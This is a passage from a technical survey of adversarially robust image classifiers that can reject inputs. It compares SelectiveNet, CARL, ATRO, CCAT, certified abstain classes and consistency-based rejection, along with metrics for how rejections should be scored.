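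These distances are several times the usual budget, but the attack had to pass a very high threshold. It had to raise the rejector's score above the median for the training images, which half of those images don't reach. A threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers is much lower, so an attacker could pass it with a smaller change. The comparison also leaves out plain confidence.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen and colleagues describe an attack that pushes both the probability of a wrong class and rectified confidence towards 1. They also use an attack that lowers rectified confidence to make the system reject the input. Because rectified confidence is a product, the attacker can lower it by reducing the learned factor or by flattening the class probabilities.

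### SelectiveNet and a fixed share of answers

Researchers had trained rejectors together with classifiers before, using other objectives. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, let the developer choose a coverage, the share of inputs that the system should answer, and train the network to make as few errors as possible on that share. A selection head gives each image a weight g(x) between 0 and 1. With ℓᵢ for the classification loss on image i, κ for the target coverage and ḡ for the average weight, the selective loss is

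$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}+\lambda\,\max(0,\ \kappa-\bar g)^2.$$

Suppose a batch has three easy images with a loss of 0.1 each and a hard one with a loss of 2.0. Answering all four gives an average loss of 0.575, and dropping the hard one lowers it to 0.1. With a target coverage of 70%, the network can drop the hard image without penalty. With a target of 90% and λ = 32, dropping it incurs a penalty of 0.72, so the network does better to keep it.

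A third head classifies every image, and developers discard it after training. Without this head, the network would focus on an easy subset of the training images before learning useful features, and overfit to that subset.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured an error of 2.43% for SelectiveNet at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for plain confidence on a standardly trained network. At 70% coverage, the errors were 0.32% and 0.42%. SelectiveNet had no consistent advantage on one dataset in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024). Its error there was 11.4% at 90% coverage, compared with 10.3% for plain confidence, and 8.1% at 85% coverage, compared with 9.2%. Each figure has a margin of about 1.4 points, so neither difference is good evidence that one method is better. ConfidNet, an earlier method that learns to predict true confidence on ordinary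 data, had an error of 11.0% at 90% coverage.

None of these experiments involved an attacker. Pang and colleagues did test SelectiveNet under attack, combining it with adversarial training in nine settings. The AUCs under PGD-10 ranged from 0.694 to 0.730, all below the 0.768 that plain confidence reached under the stronger PGD-100.

### CARL and an extra class for abstaining

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, add an eleventh class, "abstain", to the ten of CIFAR-10. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), counts abstaining on a clean image as an error but allows it at no cost on a perturbed one. One of its two losses for perturbed images is

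$$-\log\big(p_y+p_a\big),$$

where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_a that of "abstain". If a perturbed cat gets 0.10 for "cat" and 0.85 for "abstain", this loss is only 0.05, while ordinary adversarial training would give 2.30. Clean images keep the ordinary loss, which stops the network from abstaining on everything. A weight on the loss for perturbed images sets the balance between the two.

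The attack used in training has to produce a wrong label without triggering "abstain". Maximizing the loss directly often failed, because the network learned weights that didn't give the attack useful gradients. Laidlaw and Feizi instead raise the largest logit among the wrong classes relative to the larger of the logits for the true class and "abstain". A network trained against one version of this attack tended to be weak against another, so they switch between versions at random.

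They compared CARL with an adversarially trained classifier that abstains whenever an attack within a set radius can change its predicted label. In the table, "fooled" is the share of images that the classifier misclassifies without abstaining under some perturbation within 8/255. The CARL rows use the paper's other loss, the product of −log p_y and −log p_a.

| System | Clean: right | Clean: abstained | Clean: wrong | Fooled |
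|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without abstention | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Abstains within 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CARL, weight 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Abstains within 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, weight 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

CARL classifies slightly more clean images correctly than the comparison systems, with about the same protection against attacks. It was tested against the combined result of six attacks and the comparison systems against only one, so its advantage may be larger than these results suggest. It also doesn't need to run an attack on each incoming image. Its clearest success is reducing errors on clean images to about 1%, although nothing in the objective requires it to abstain on clean images. The drawback is that it rejects between a third and a half of all clean images.

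CARL did much worse in Pang and colleagues' test. Under PGD-100 at 8/255, its AUC for detecting errors was 0.539, barely better than chance. The training objective may partly explain this. When the classifier could label a perturbed image correctly, abstaining gives the same low loss as doing so, so training does little to make the score separate right from wrong predictions on perturbed images.

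### ATRO and a fixed price for each refusal

*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) penalizes every rejection, whether or not an attacker has altered the input. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and a fixed amount c, below 1/2, for a rejection. With c = 0.3, rejecting has the lower expected penalty when the chance of an error is above 30%. In a task with two classes, a rejection penalty of 1/2 or more would remove any reason to reject, because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

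Training minimizes the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce, using one function to predict the label and another to decide whether to refuse. The attacker can therefore do damage by causing an error or by forcing a refusal. CARL's objective does not account for forced refusals.

Kato and colleagues developed the method for two classes and tested it on whether a CIFAR-10 image shows an airplane. Under attack at 8/255, the error rate was 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for a similar network with a rejector but no adversarial training. The two systems refused about the same share of images, 3.8% and 4.1%, so most of the improvement probably came from adversarial training of the classifier. An error rate of 16.7% is still high for this task, since always answering "not an airplane" would be wrong on only 10% of images if the test set kept its ten classes in equal numbers.

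They also trained SelectiveNet adversarially. Its error under attack at 8/255 fell from 67.7% to 46.8%, while its error without an attack rose from 3.30% to 8.04%. It rejected 28.3% of the attacked images, and they count only 24.5% of those rejections as correct.

### The rejectors on one test

Pang and colleagues' experiment puts these objectives side by side on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The attack is again PGD-100 at 8/255.

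| Rejector | What training rewards | Clean: AUC | Attacked: AUC | Attacked: TPR-95 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Correct labels only | 0.857 | 0.768 | 57.30% |
| Rectified confidence | A close estimate of true confidence | 0.861 | 0.776 | 58.21% |
| Energy-based detection | Different scores for right and wrong predictions | 0.832 | 0.763 | 57.04% |
| SelectiveNet | Few errors at a set coverage | 0.796 | 0.730 | 56.41% |
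| ATRO | Low worst-case cost, with a price per refusal | 0.669 | 0.654 | 36.04% |
| CARL | A right answer or abstention under attack | 0.682 | 0.539 | 51.67% |

Only rectified confidence beats plain confidence here. It starts with an advantage, since a constant factor of 1 would make it identical to plain confidence, while the other methods have to learn a score largely from scratch. Those methods' results also depend on how well Pang and colleagues adapted them. ATRO, designed for two classes, reached only 73.42% TPR-95 accuracy on clean images, which suggests that its classifier was weak as well as its rejector.

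The order differs on the wider WRN-34-10 network with a perturbation budget of 16/255, where rectified confidence had a TPR-95 accuracy of 36.52%, slightly below energy-based detection (36.92%) and SelectiveNet (37.63%).

### Signature-guided training of a separate verifier

A newer method leaves the classifier alone and trains a second network to check its labels. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start with a standardly trained ResNet-18 and a copy of it, the verifier. The classifier never changes. The verifier learns from images altered to fool both networks:

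1. For each class, find up to 256 internal activations of the classifier that best distinguish real members of the class from attacked images that the classifier mistakes for it. Their typical values on clean images form the class's "signature".
2. Alter a training image within 8/255 so that the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label, the verifier loses the true label and the activations resemble the wrong class's signature.
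3. Train the verifier to give the altered image its true label, while keeping its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's.

At deployment the system discards the signatures. It rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label.

This design targets errors, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far present and test it as adversarial detection. The verifier never learns a label for "altered", so the system accepts an attacked image if the classifier still labels it correctly and the verifier agrees. The evaluation, however, measures how well the system separates clean images from attacked ones. Each test uses 2,000 clean images and 1,000 successful attacks, and leaves out failed attacks. The classifier mislabels about 130 of the clean CIFAR-10 images, and rejecting one of them counts as a false alarm. The labels "altered" and "wrong" agree for about 96%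 of the images in this test set, so the results provide little evidence of how the verifier would treat images where the two labels differ.

Under an attack on both networks at 8/255, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.791, compared with 0.027 for plain confidence attacked in the same way. The verifier's AUC can't be compared with the 0.776 for rectified confidence, which was measured on a different kind of network and only on attacked images. Even with the verifier, 57% of the successful attacks got past the system, and an ℓ2 attack got past it 96% of the time.

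The signatures seem to hurt detection. Without them, the AUC rose to 0.832 and fewer attacks got through (51%), although the verifier was less accurate on clean images. Detection depended mostly on training against the attack, and removing that training lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.010 in one run. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test the verifier behind an adversarially trained classifier.

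## What it costs to reject an input

CARL does not penalize a network for abstaining on perturbed images, while ATRO applies a fixed penalty to every rejection. Researchers also disagree about how to score rejections in testing, where one measure counts rejecting a perturbed image as a full error and another counts it as a success. The same system can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the measure.

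### Three ways to count a rejection

For an input x with true label y, the system outputs f(x), which is either a label or ⊥ for a rejection. An attacker can replace x with any x′ at a distance d(x, x′) of at most ε.

Standard robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, accepts nothing but the right label:

$$R_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\neq y\big]\Big].$$

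If a user needs an answer, it makes sense to count a refusal as being as bad as a wrong label, because an attacker who can force refusals can make the system unusable.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a measure that lets the system reject anything an attacker has altered:

$$R^{\mathrm{det}}_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]\Big].$$

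Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this quantity. The attacker wins only by getting the system to accept a wrong label. The system still has to label the clean image correctly. Without this requirement, it could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Chen and colleagues object that refusing a perturbed input often does have a cost, such as a denied service or a person's time. They argue that a system should not refuse a slightly perturbed input that it could have classified correctly, but that refusing may be the best option after a large change. Their cost ℓ(r) for rejecting an input therefore depends on the size r of the perturbation, and it never rises as r grows. The total robust loss is

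$$L_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} c(x')\Big],$$

where c(x′) is 0 for the right label, 1 for a wrong label and ℓ(d(x, x′)) for a rejection. They use two forms of ℓ. The step loss charges the full cost up to a chosen fraction α₀ of the budget and nothing beyond it, while the ramp loss falls gradually:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{step}}(r)=\mathbf{1}[r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon],\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{ramp}}(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{t}.$$

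With α₀ = 0, the step loss gives robust error with detection. With α₀ = 1, it gives standard robust error.

An evaluator who doesn't know the cost of a rejection in advance can report a robustness curve A(α) for α from 0 to 1. A(α) is the share of inputs that the system labels correctly under every perturbation up to αε, and either labels correctly or rejects under every larger perturbation up to ε. At α = 0 the curve equals robust accuracy with detection. It can only fall as α grows, and at α = 1 it equals standard robust accuracy. The difference between these two values is the share of inputs on which an attacker can force a rejection but not an accepted error.

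The curve also contains the other losses. The step loss is 1 − A(α₀), and the ramp loss is

$$t\int_0^1\big(1-A(\alpha)\big)(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha.$$

### One rejector, six scores

Suppose an evaluator attacks an imagined system on 100 images with a budget of 8/255 and finds the following:

| Images | Worst outcome the attacker can cause |
|---|---|
| 40 | None: the system labels every perturbed copy correctly |
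| 10 | A rejection, which takes a change of 4/255 |
| 20 | A rejection, which takes a change of 1/255 |
| 5 | No attack needed: the system rejects the clean image |
| 25 | An accepted wrong label |

The 25 accepted errors and the five clean rejections cost 1 each under every measure. The other 30 rejections make the difference:

| Cost of rejecting a perturbed image | Loss |
|---|---|
| Same as an error | 60% |
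| Free | 30% |
| Step, full cost up to 0.8/255 (α₀ = 0.1) | 30% |
| Step, full cost up to 2/255 (α₀ = 0.25) | 50% |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 52.5% |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 42.3% |

For the ramp with t = 1, a rejection at 1/255 adds 7/8 to the loss and one at 4/255 adds 1/2, so the total loss is 30 + 20 × 7/8 + 10 × 1/2 = 52.5 per 100 images. The robustness curve stays at 70% until α reaches 1/8, then drops to 50%, and drops to 40% at α = 1/2.

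The five rejected clean images count as full errors even if the classifier would have mislabelled all of them. None of these measures counts it as a benefit when rejection catches errors that happen without an attacker. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network rejected 13.00% of clean images and raised accuracy on the rest from 84.84% to 90.55%. Wrong answers therefore fell from 15.2% to 8.2% of all clean images. Right answers also fell, from 84.8% to 78.8%, and the three measures include only that fall. TPR-95 accuracy and a fixed penalty per rejection both count the reduction in errors as a benefit.

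### What free rejection encourages

A perfect perturbation detector and a perfect error detector both accept every correct clean answer and no successful adversarial example. If rejections carry no penalty, the robust accuracy with detection therefore equals the classifier's clean accuracy for both detectors. The table shows what they would achieve on the two ResNet-18 networks from Pang and colleagues' 2021 experiment if no attack were stronger than PGD-10.

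| Network and detector | Robust accuracy with detection | Standard robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, perturbation detector | 95.36% | 0% |
| Standard training, error detector | 95.36% | 0.22% |
| Adversarial training, perturbation detector | 82.67% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, error detector | 82.67% | 53.58% |

Robust accuracy with detection doesn't distinguish between the two detectors, and it is almost 13 points higher for the standardly trained network. A developer who optimizes this measure has good reason to look for signs of tampering but none to preserve correct answers on perturbed images.

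Nobody has such a perfect detector, and Tramèr gives a reason to doubt that anyone will soon. He proves that a detector that works at budget ε implies a classifier that works without rejection at budget ε/2. The classifier handles an image x̂, which an attacker has moved by up to ε/2 from a clean image x, in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that input.

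The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance the detector either rejects an input or labels it correctly, so it must label the accepted input correctly. The argument resembles one in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

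The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the best result on CIFAR-10 without extra data was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. By the same argument, the perfect perturbation detector in the table would imply a classifier with 95.36% robust accuracy at 4/255.

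The theorem also holds in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields an equally slow detector that is robust at ε, though the detector's clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy. If computation is ignored, allowing a model to reject inputs without penalty therefore doubles the perturbation budget at which it can be robust.

Rejecting more perturbed images usually means rejecting more clean ones as well. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove for a two-class problem that a classifier with an abstain option can become more robust only by performing worse on unaltered inputs, whichever region it abstains in. They observed the same trade-off numerically on the ten-class MNIST dataset. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) is more positive, proving that abstaining can protect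 a classifier in a setting where robust classification is otherwise provably hard. It also warns that a classifier with a high abstention rate will answer "don't know" on natural images and be useless.

### Training a network to be unsure about altered images

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) takes free rejection as its starting point. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, begin with a weakness of ordinary adversarial training, which asks for high confidence in the true class everywhere within the budget. They argue that a network can't extend this behaviour to larger changes in any meaningful way, since high confidence makes no sense in arbitrary regions of the input space. As a result, attackers often find successful adversarial examples just outside the training budget. Equal probabilities for all classes are a more sensible default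 far from the data, so CCAT teaches the network to approach them as the perturbation grows:

1. Leave half of each training batch clean and attack the other half.
2. In the attack, search within the budget for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability. An error with low confidence would be harmless, because the system would reject it.
3. Replace the true label of each attacked image with a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all K classes.
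4. Update the network on both halves.

The target in step 3 is

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho},$$

where onehot(y) gives the true class a probability of 1. With ten classes, a budget of 8/255 and ρ = 10, the target probability of the true class is 100% for a clean image, 34% after a change of 1/255, 15% after 2/255 and 10% at the full budget. At deployment the system rejects low-confidence inputs, with a threshold that loses at most 1% of the correctly classified clean images.

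Stutz and colleagues also show how their method, CCAT, can avoid a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. In their example, the data consist of two points, 0 and ε, with different labels, and 90% of the examples lie at 0. An attacker can move either point onto the other. Ordinary adversarial training therefore trains the classifier toward both labels at each point, and at best it gives both points the more common label and misclassifies 10% of the clean examples. CCAT trains toward the true label on clean examples and toward equal probabilities on examples moved by the full ε. The clean examples then make the true label more probable at each point, so the error is zero.

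Unlike ordinary adversarial training, CCAT doesn't train the network to give perturbed images their true labels. When a perturbation uses the full budget, the training target contains no information about the class. The network learns to recognize altered images and assign them low confidence, so its rejector is aimed at perturbations even though it uses the same score as an ordinary confidence threshold. CCAT no longer aims to classify perturbed images correctly, which is the main benefit of adversarial training.

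Stutz and colleagues report that a network trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) on ℓ∞ attacks alone also resisted larger ℓ∞ changes and attacks in three other norms, and had better clean accuracy than a network trained with ordinary adversarial training. Chen and colleagues later found a stronger attack, which lowered CCAT's robust accuracy with detection from 43.7% to 27.7% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. An ordinary adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold kept 50.0%.

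### The MNIST case

CCAT did much better on MNIST. Chen and colleagues trained networks with a budget of 0.3 and attacked them with a budget of 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold failed on every digit. CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% and rejected only 1.82% of clean digits.

However, for 99.30% of the test digits, an attacker could make the system refuse by changing pixel values by no more than 0.02, a twentieth of the budget. CCAT's training target explains why, since with ρ = 10 and a training budget of 0.3, a change of 0.02 lowers the target probability of the true class to about 55%. Clean digits usually get far higher confidence, so a threshold that keeps 99% of the correctly classified ones is probably above 55%.

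The next table gives the total robust loss for CCAT and for adversarial training with a confidence threshold ("AT"), measured on 1,000 test images per dataset.

| Cost of rejecting a perturbed image | MNIST, 0.4: AT | MNIST, 0.4: CCAT | CIFAR-10, 8/255: AT | CIFAR-10, 8/255: CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100% | 24.5% | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| Full up to 1% of the budget | 100% | 25.2% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
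| Full up to 5% of the budget | 100% | 99.4% | 50.1% | 100% |
| Full up to 10% of the budget | 100% | 100% | 50.1% | 100% |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 100% | 91.4% | 50.3% | 96.9% |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 100% | 95.5% | 50.7% | 98.4% |

CCAT's advantage on MNIST disappears once rejecting slightly perturbed inputs is penalized. On CIFAR-10, the loss from the confidence threshold hardly changes with the penalty, because few of the images that survive the attack can be pushed below the threshold by a small change. A classifier can also reach high robust accuracy with detection without needless rejections. Chen and colleagues' own rejector, which refuses an input when a nearby one gets a different label, had a loss on MNIST of 9.6% with no penalty for rejecting perturbed inputs and 9.8% with the full penalty for perturbations up to a tenth of the budget.

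The CCAT figures describe the worst small perturbation an attacker can find, so they don't imply that CCAT refuses most digits with a little random noise added. On CIFAR-10, the attack also works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers to the network. A change of 5% of the budget is 0.4/255 there, less than half the gap between neighbouring values in an ordinary image file, so saving the image would round it away. On MNIST, 5% of the budget is about 5/255, which would survive rounding.

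### Abstain classes with a guarantee

All of these figures depend on which attacks researchers tried. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues developed a network that can abstain. A developer can prove, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget makes this network misclassify the image without abstaining. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) describes and extends this design.

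Like CARL's network, this one has an extra output class, a, for "abstain". To certify an image, the developer uses interval bound propagation, which calculates how far each number inside the network can move. Each pixel value lies in an interval of ε on either side of the original. If a unit in the next layer computes twice one value minus another, and these lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a set Z that contains every combination of logits z that an attacker could produce. The image is certified if, for every wrong class k,

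$$\min_{z\in Z}\ \max\big(z_y-z_k,\ z_a-z_k\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

An image is certified if, whatever the attacker does, each wrong class scores no higher than the true class or "abstain". The intervals used to check this are usually wider than necessary, so the method can fail to certify a safe image. Certified error can't underestimate the true error, but error measured with attacks can.

Training minimizes the sum of three losses,

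$$L_{\mathrm{robust}}+\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{abstain}}+\lambda_2L_{\mathrm{clean}},$$

where the first is the ordinary adversarial training loss and the last is the ordinary loss on clean images. The middle one takes the worst perturbation but charges only for the better of two outcomes:

$$L_{\mathrm{abstain}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min\big(L(x+\delta,y),\ L(x+\delta,a)\big).$$

This term doesn't penalize abstaining on a perturbed image. But L_robust still rewards the right label, unlike CCAT's target at the full budget. The developer can't compute the worst perturbation exactly, so training uses upper bounds on the losses, computed with the same interval method.

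Baharlouei and colleagues argue that a single abstain class may not cover every kind of altered image. In their toy example, real data cluster around 0 and altered data around −10 and 10. With one abstain class, a linear boundary can cut off only one of the altered clusters, and the error rate is about 34%. Adding a second abstain class brings it below 10%. In practice, several abstain classes tended to learn the same thing, and ten of them did worse than one on CIFAR-10. Penalizing abstain classes that contribute too little fixed this.

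The table shows their results for deep networks on CIFAR-10. Clean error includes abstaining on a clean image.

| Network | 8/255: clean error | 8/255: certified error | 16/255: clean error | 16/255: certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| One abstain class | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several abstain classes | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |
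| Several, with a tighter verifier | 56.72% | 57.55% | 66.25% | 62.81% |

At 8/255, adding one abstain class lowered certified error by 4.8 points and raised clean error by 5.1 points. The last row uses a slower proof method on the same networks, so its improvement comes from the verifier, not better training. In every row, the guarantee comes with a clean error above 50%, compared with about 15% for Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

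For the networks with several abstain classes, certified error at 16/255 is lower than clean error. This is possible because the certificate allows the network to abstain on clean images as well as perturbed ones, so a network that always abstained would have a certified error of zero. Robust error with detection includes every clean error, so it must be at least 66.25% for these networks. Their advantage over the network with no abstain class is therefore smaller than the difference in certified error.

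Chen and colleagues trained the one-class design with PGD instead of interval bounds, which removes the guarantee. Its robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 46.7%, slightly below the 47.6% of an adversarially trained network that never rejects. The loss was 53.3% under every rejection penalty they tried, which suggests the network hardly ever used its abstain class under attack.

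### Which cost fits which system

Whether a classifier should be allowed to reject perturbed inputs without penalty depends on who is harmed by the rejection. If a phone refuses to unlock for a doctored photo of its owner, only the impostor loses anything, and the owner can still type a passcode, so it is reasonable not to penalize the rejection. This is much less reasonable when the attacker can alter inputs that other people depend on. In Chen and colleagues' example, a self-driving system that rejects a perturbed "speed limit 60" sign may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to adjust the speed. If nobody can take over in time, a rejection may be as bad as an error, and standard robust accuracy is the right measure.

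A rejection loss that depends on the size of the perturbation suits cases in between, where a person can step in, but not every time someone slightly alters a few pixels. A step loss makes sense if the operator knows how much change the system must tolerate, for instance from image compression, and a ramp loss makes sense if there is no clear limit. Both use the size of the perturbation as a rough proxy for how hard the image is to read. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could also depend on the input itself, for example if rejecting a stop sign were worse than rejecting a parking sign.

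The choice matters less on a standardly trained model. Under a strong attack at 8/255, its standard robust accuracy is close to zero with any rejector, so that measure can't rank detectors. Rejecting inputs also loses almost no correct answers. Very small perturbations are an exception. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the standardly trained network that Yun and colleagues attacked still classified about 40% of images correctly, and a detector that rejects all of those images loses those correct answers.

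Adversarial training is meant to make a model classify perturbed inputs correctly, but robust accuracy with detection doesn't show whether the model still does so once a rejector is added. Evaluators who use this metric should therefore also report at least the other end of the robustness curve.

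## Rejecting when nearby inputs or a second model give another answer

Chen and colleagues propose consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which rejects an input when a nearby input gets a different label. CPR only searches around each incoming image and needs no extra training or output head, so a developer can add it to any classifier.

### The search around each input

For an input x, CPR works as follows:

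1. Run the classifier on x and record the predicted label.
2. Starting from x, take m PGD steps that raise the loss on the predicted label, without moving further than a distance s from x. This distance is the consistency radius.
3. Run the classifier on the point where the search ends.
4. Return the predicted label if it is still the same there, and refuse the input if it has changed.

To search, the operator runs an ordinary attack on the incoming image. The attack moves the image away from the predicted label because the operator doesn't know the true one. It has no random start, so the same input always gets the same decision.

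The radius is much smaller than the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues chose a radius of s = 0.0055 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.4/255, so that the system would refuse about 5% of correctly classified clean images. With m = 10, each decision takes ten forward and backward passes plus two more forward passes, while a confidence threshold needs one forward pass.

### Why it refuses points near the decision boundary

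The decision boundary consists of the points where the predicted label changes, and an image's margin is its distance from that boundary. If the search never missed a label change, CPR would refuse exactly those inputs whose margin is within s, which form a band along both sides of the boundary. To get a misclassified image accepted, an attacker would have to push it across the boundary and then a further distance s to leave the band.

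Chen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let RA(u) be the classifier's robust accuracy at budget u without rejection, and let A(α) be the robustness curve of the system with CPR. Then

$$A(\alpha)\ \ge\ \mathrm{RA}\big(\max(\alpha\varepsilon+s,\ \varepsilon-s)\big).$$

The proof considers the two ways in which the system can fail on an image x:

- **The attacker forces a refusal with a change of at most αε.** The refused input x′ has a neighbour within s that gets a different label. The two labels can't both be right, so the classifier makes an error somewhere within αε + s of x.
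- **The attacker gets a wrong label accepted with a change of at most ε.** Every point within s of the accepted input x″ then has the same wrong label. Moving from x″ a distance s straight back towards x leads to one of these points, which is at most ε − s from x. The classifier therefore makes an error within ε − s of x.

If the classifier makes no error within the larger of these two distances, neither failure can happen. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but neither step depends on the number of classes. Both steps assume a perfect search, but PGD can miss a label change.

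In their example, the classifier labels every clean image correctly and every image has a margin of at least three quarters of the budget. They set the consistency radius to a quarter of the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the smallest margin is 6/255 and the radius is 2/255. The table shows an image with the smallest margin as the attacker pushes it straight towards the boundary.

| Change | Position | Classifier alone | With CPR |
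|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6/255 before the boundary | Right | Right |
| 3/255 | 3/255 before the boundary | Right | Right |
| 5/255 | 1/255 before the boundary | Right | Refuses |
| 7/255 | 1/255 past the boundary | Wrong | Refuses |

Even with the full budget, the attacker can move the image no more than 2/255 past the boundary, so a wrong label is never accepted. Forcing a refusal takes a change of at least 4/255, half the budget. The total robust loss is therefore zero for any step loss that penalizes refusals only on changes smaller than 4/255. Without rejection, the attacker could cause an error on every image with a margin between 6/255 and 8/255.

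The band also increases the loss on some images. The classifier alone correctly labels an image with a margin of 9/255 under every allowed perturbation, but a change of 7/255 brings the image within 2/255 of the boundary, and CPR rejects it. Under a ramp loss that falls linearly to 0 at a perturbation of 8/255, this rejection raises the image's loss from 0 to 1/8. For an image with a margin of 7/255, CPR lowers the loss from 1 to 3/8. Whether CPR helps overall depends on how many images have margins just below the budget and how many have margins just above it.

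### Why the classifier needs wide margins

The guarantee is limited by the classifier's robust accuracy at a somewhat smaller budget. For a standardly trained network, that accuracy is close to zero at 6/255 as well as at 8/255, so the guarantee covers almost no images. A larger rejection radius doesn't help, because clean images close to the decision boundary would be rejected too.

Two results show how large this difference is. CPR with a radius of 1.4/255 rejected 9.57% of clean CIFAR-10 images on an adversarially trained ResNet-20. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* tested a related detector on a standardly trained VGG16. With a budget of 1.5/255, that detector rejected 80% of clean images, and with 2/255, 90.5%. The networks and exact rules also differ, but hardly enough to explain an eightfold gap.

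Chen and colleagues tested CPR only on adversarially trained networks, using ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. They set every rejector's threshold to reject about 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the total robust loss. The networks were trained for a budget of 8/255, so testing at 16/255 allows larger changes than training did.

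| Training and rejector | 8/255, free refusal | 8/255, straight-line ramp | 16/255, free refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 50.0% | 51.5% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary, rectified confidence | 51.2% | 52.4% | 88.7% |
| Ordinary, CPR | 43.3% | 46.4% | 82.9% |
| TRADES, confidence | 50.0% | 50.7% | 84.9% |
| TRADES, CPR | 42.9% | 45.7% | 78.1% |

CPR has the lowest loss in every column. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured robustness on 1,000 images, so each loss has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. A gap of about seven points on the same images is unlikely to be due to chance. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the gap was larger, with losses of 44.2% for CPR and 53.9% for confidence.

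The size of the gain fits the theorem. Without rejection, the ordinary adversarially trained network had 84.84% accuracy on clean images, 47.6% at 8/255 and 10.8% at 16/255, so its accuracy fell almost linearly with the budget. Linear interpolation gives about 54% at 6.6/255, which is the 8/255 budget minus the consistency radius of 1.4/255. CPR's robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 was 56.7%, slightly above this floor. For a budget of 16/255, the same calculation gives about 17%, and the measured figure was 17.1%. Most of CPR's benefit on this network therefore comes from reducing the attacker's effective budget by 1.4/255.

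At the other end of the robustness curve, where every rejection of a perturbed input counts as an error, the system with CPR had a robust accuracy of at most 44.4%, compared with 47.6% for the same network without rejection.

CPR's advantage over a confidence threshold appears under attack. On clean images, the two are about equally selective. CPR's rejections there removed 5.3 percentage points of wrong answers and 4.3 points of right ones, while the confidence threshold's removed 6.9 and 6.1 points.

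### Attacks on the search

An attacker who knows about CPR needs an image that gets a wrong label and keeps it during the search. Chen and colleagues try each wrong class j in turn and maximize

$$\log h_j(z)+\log h_j(T(z)),$$

where h_j is the probability of class j and T(z) is the point where the search from z ends. T has no simple gradient. The attack therefore runs the whole search to compute the objective, but treats T as if it returned z unchanged when it computes the gradient. This is a reasonable approximation when the radius is small.

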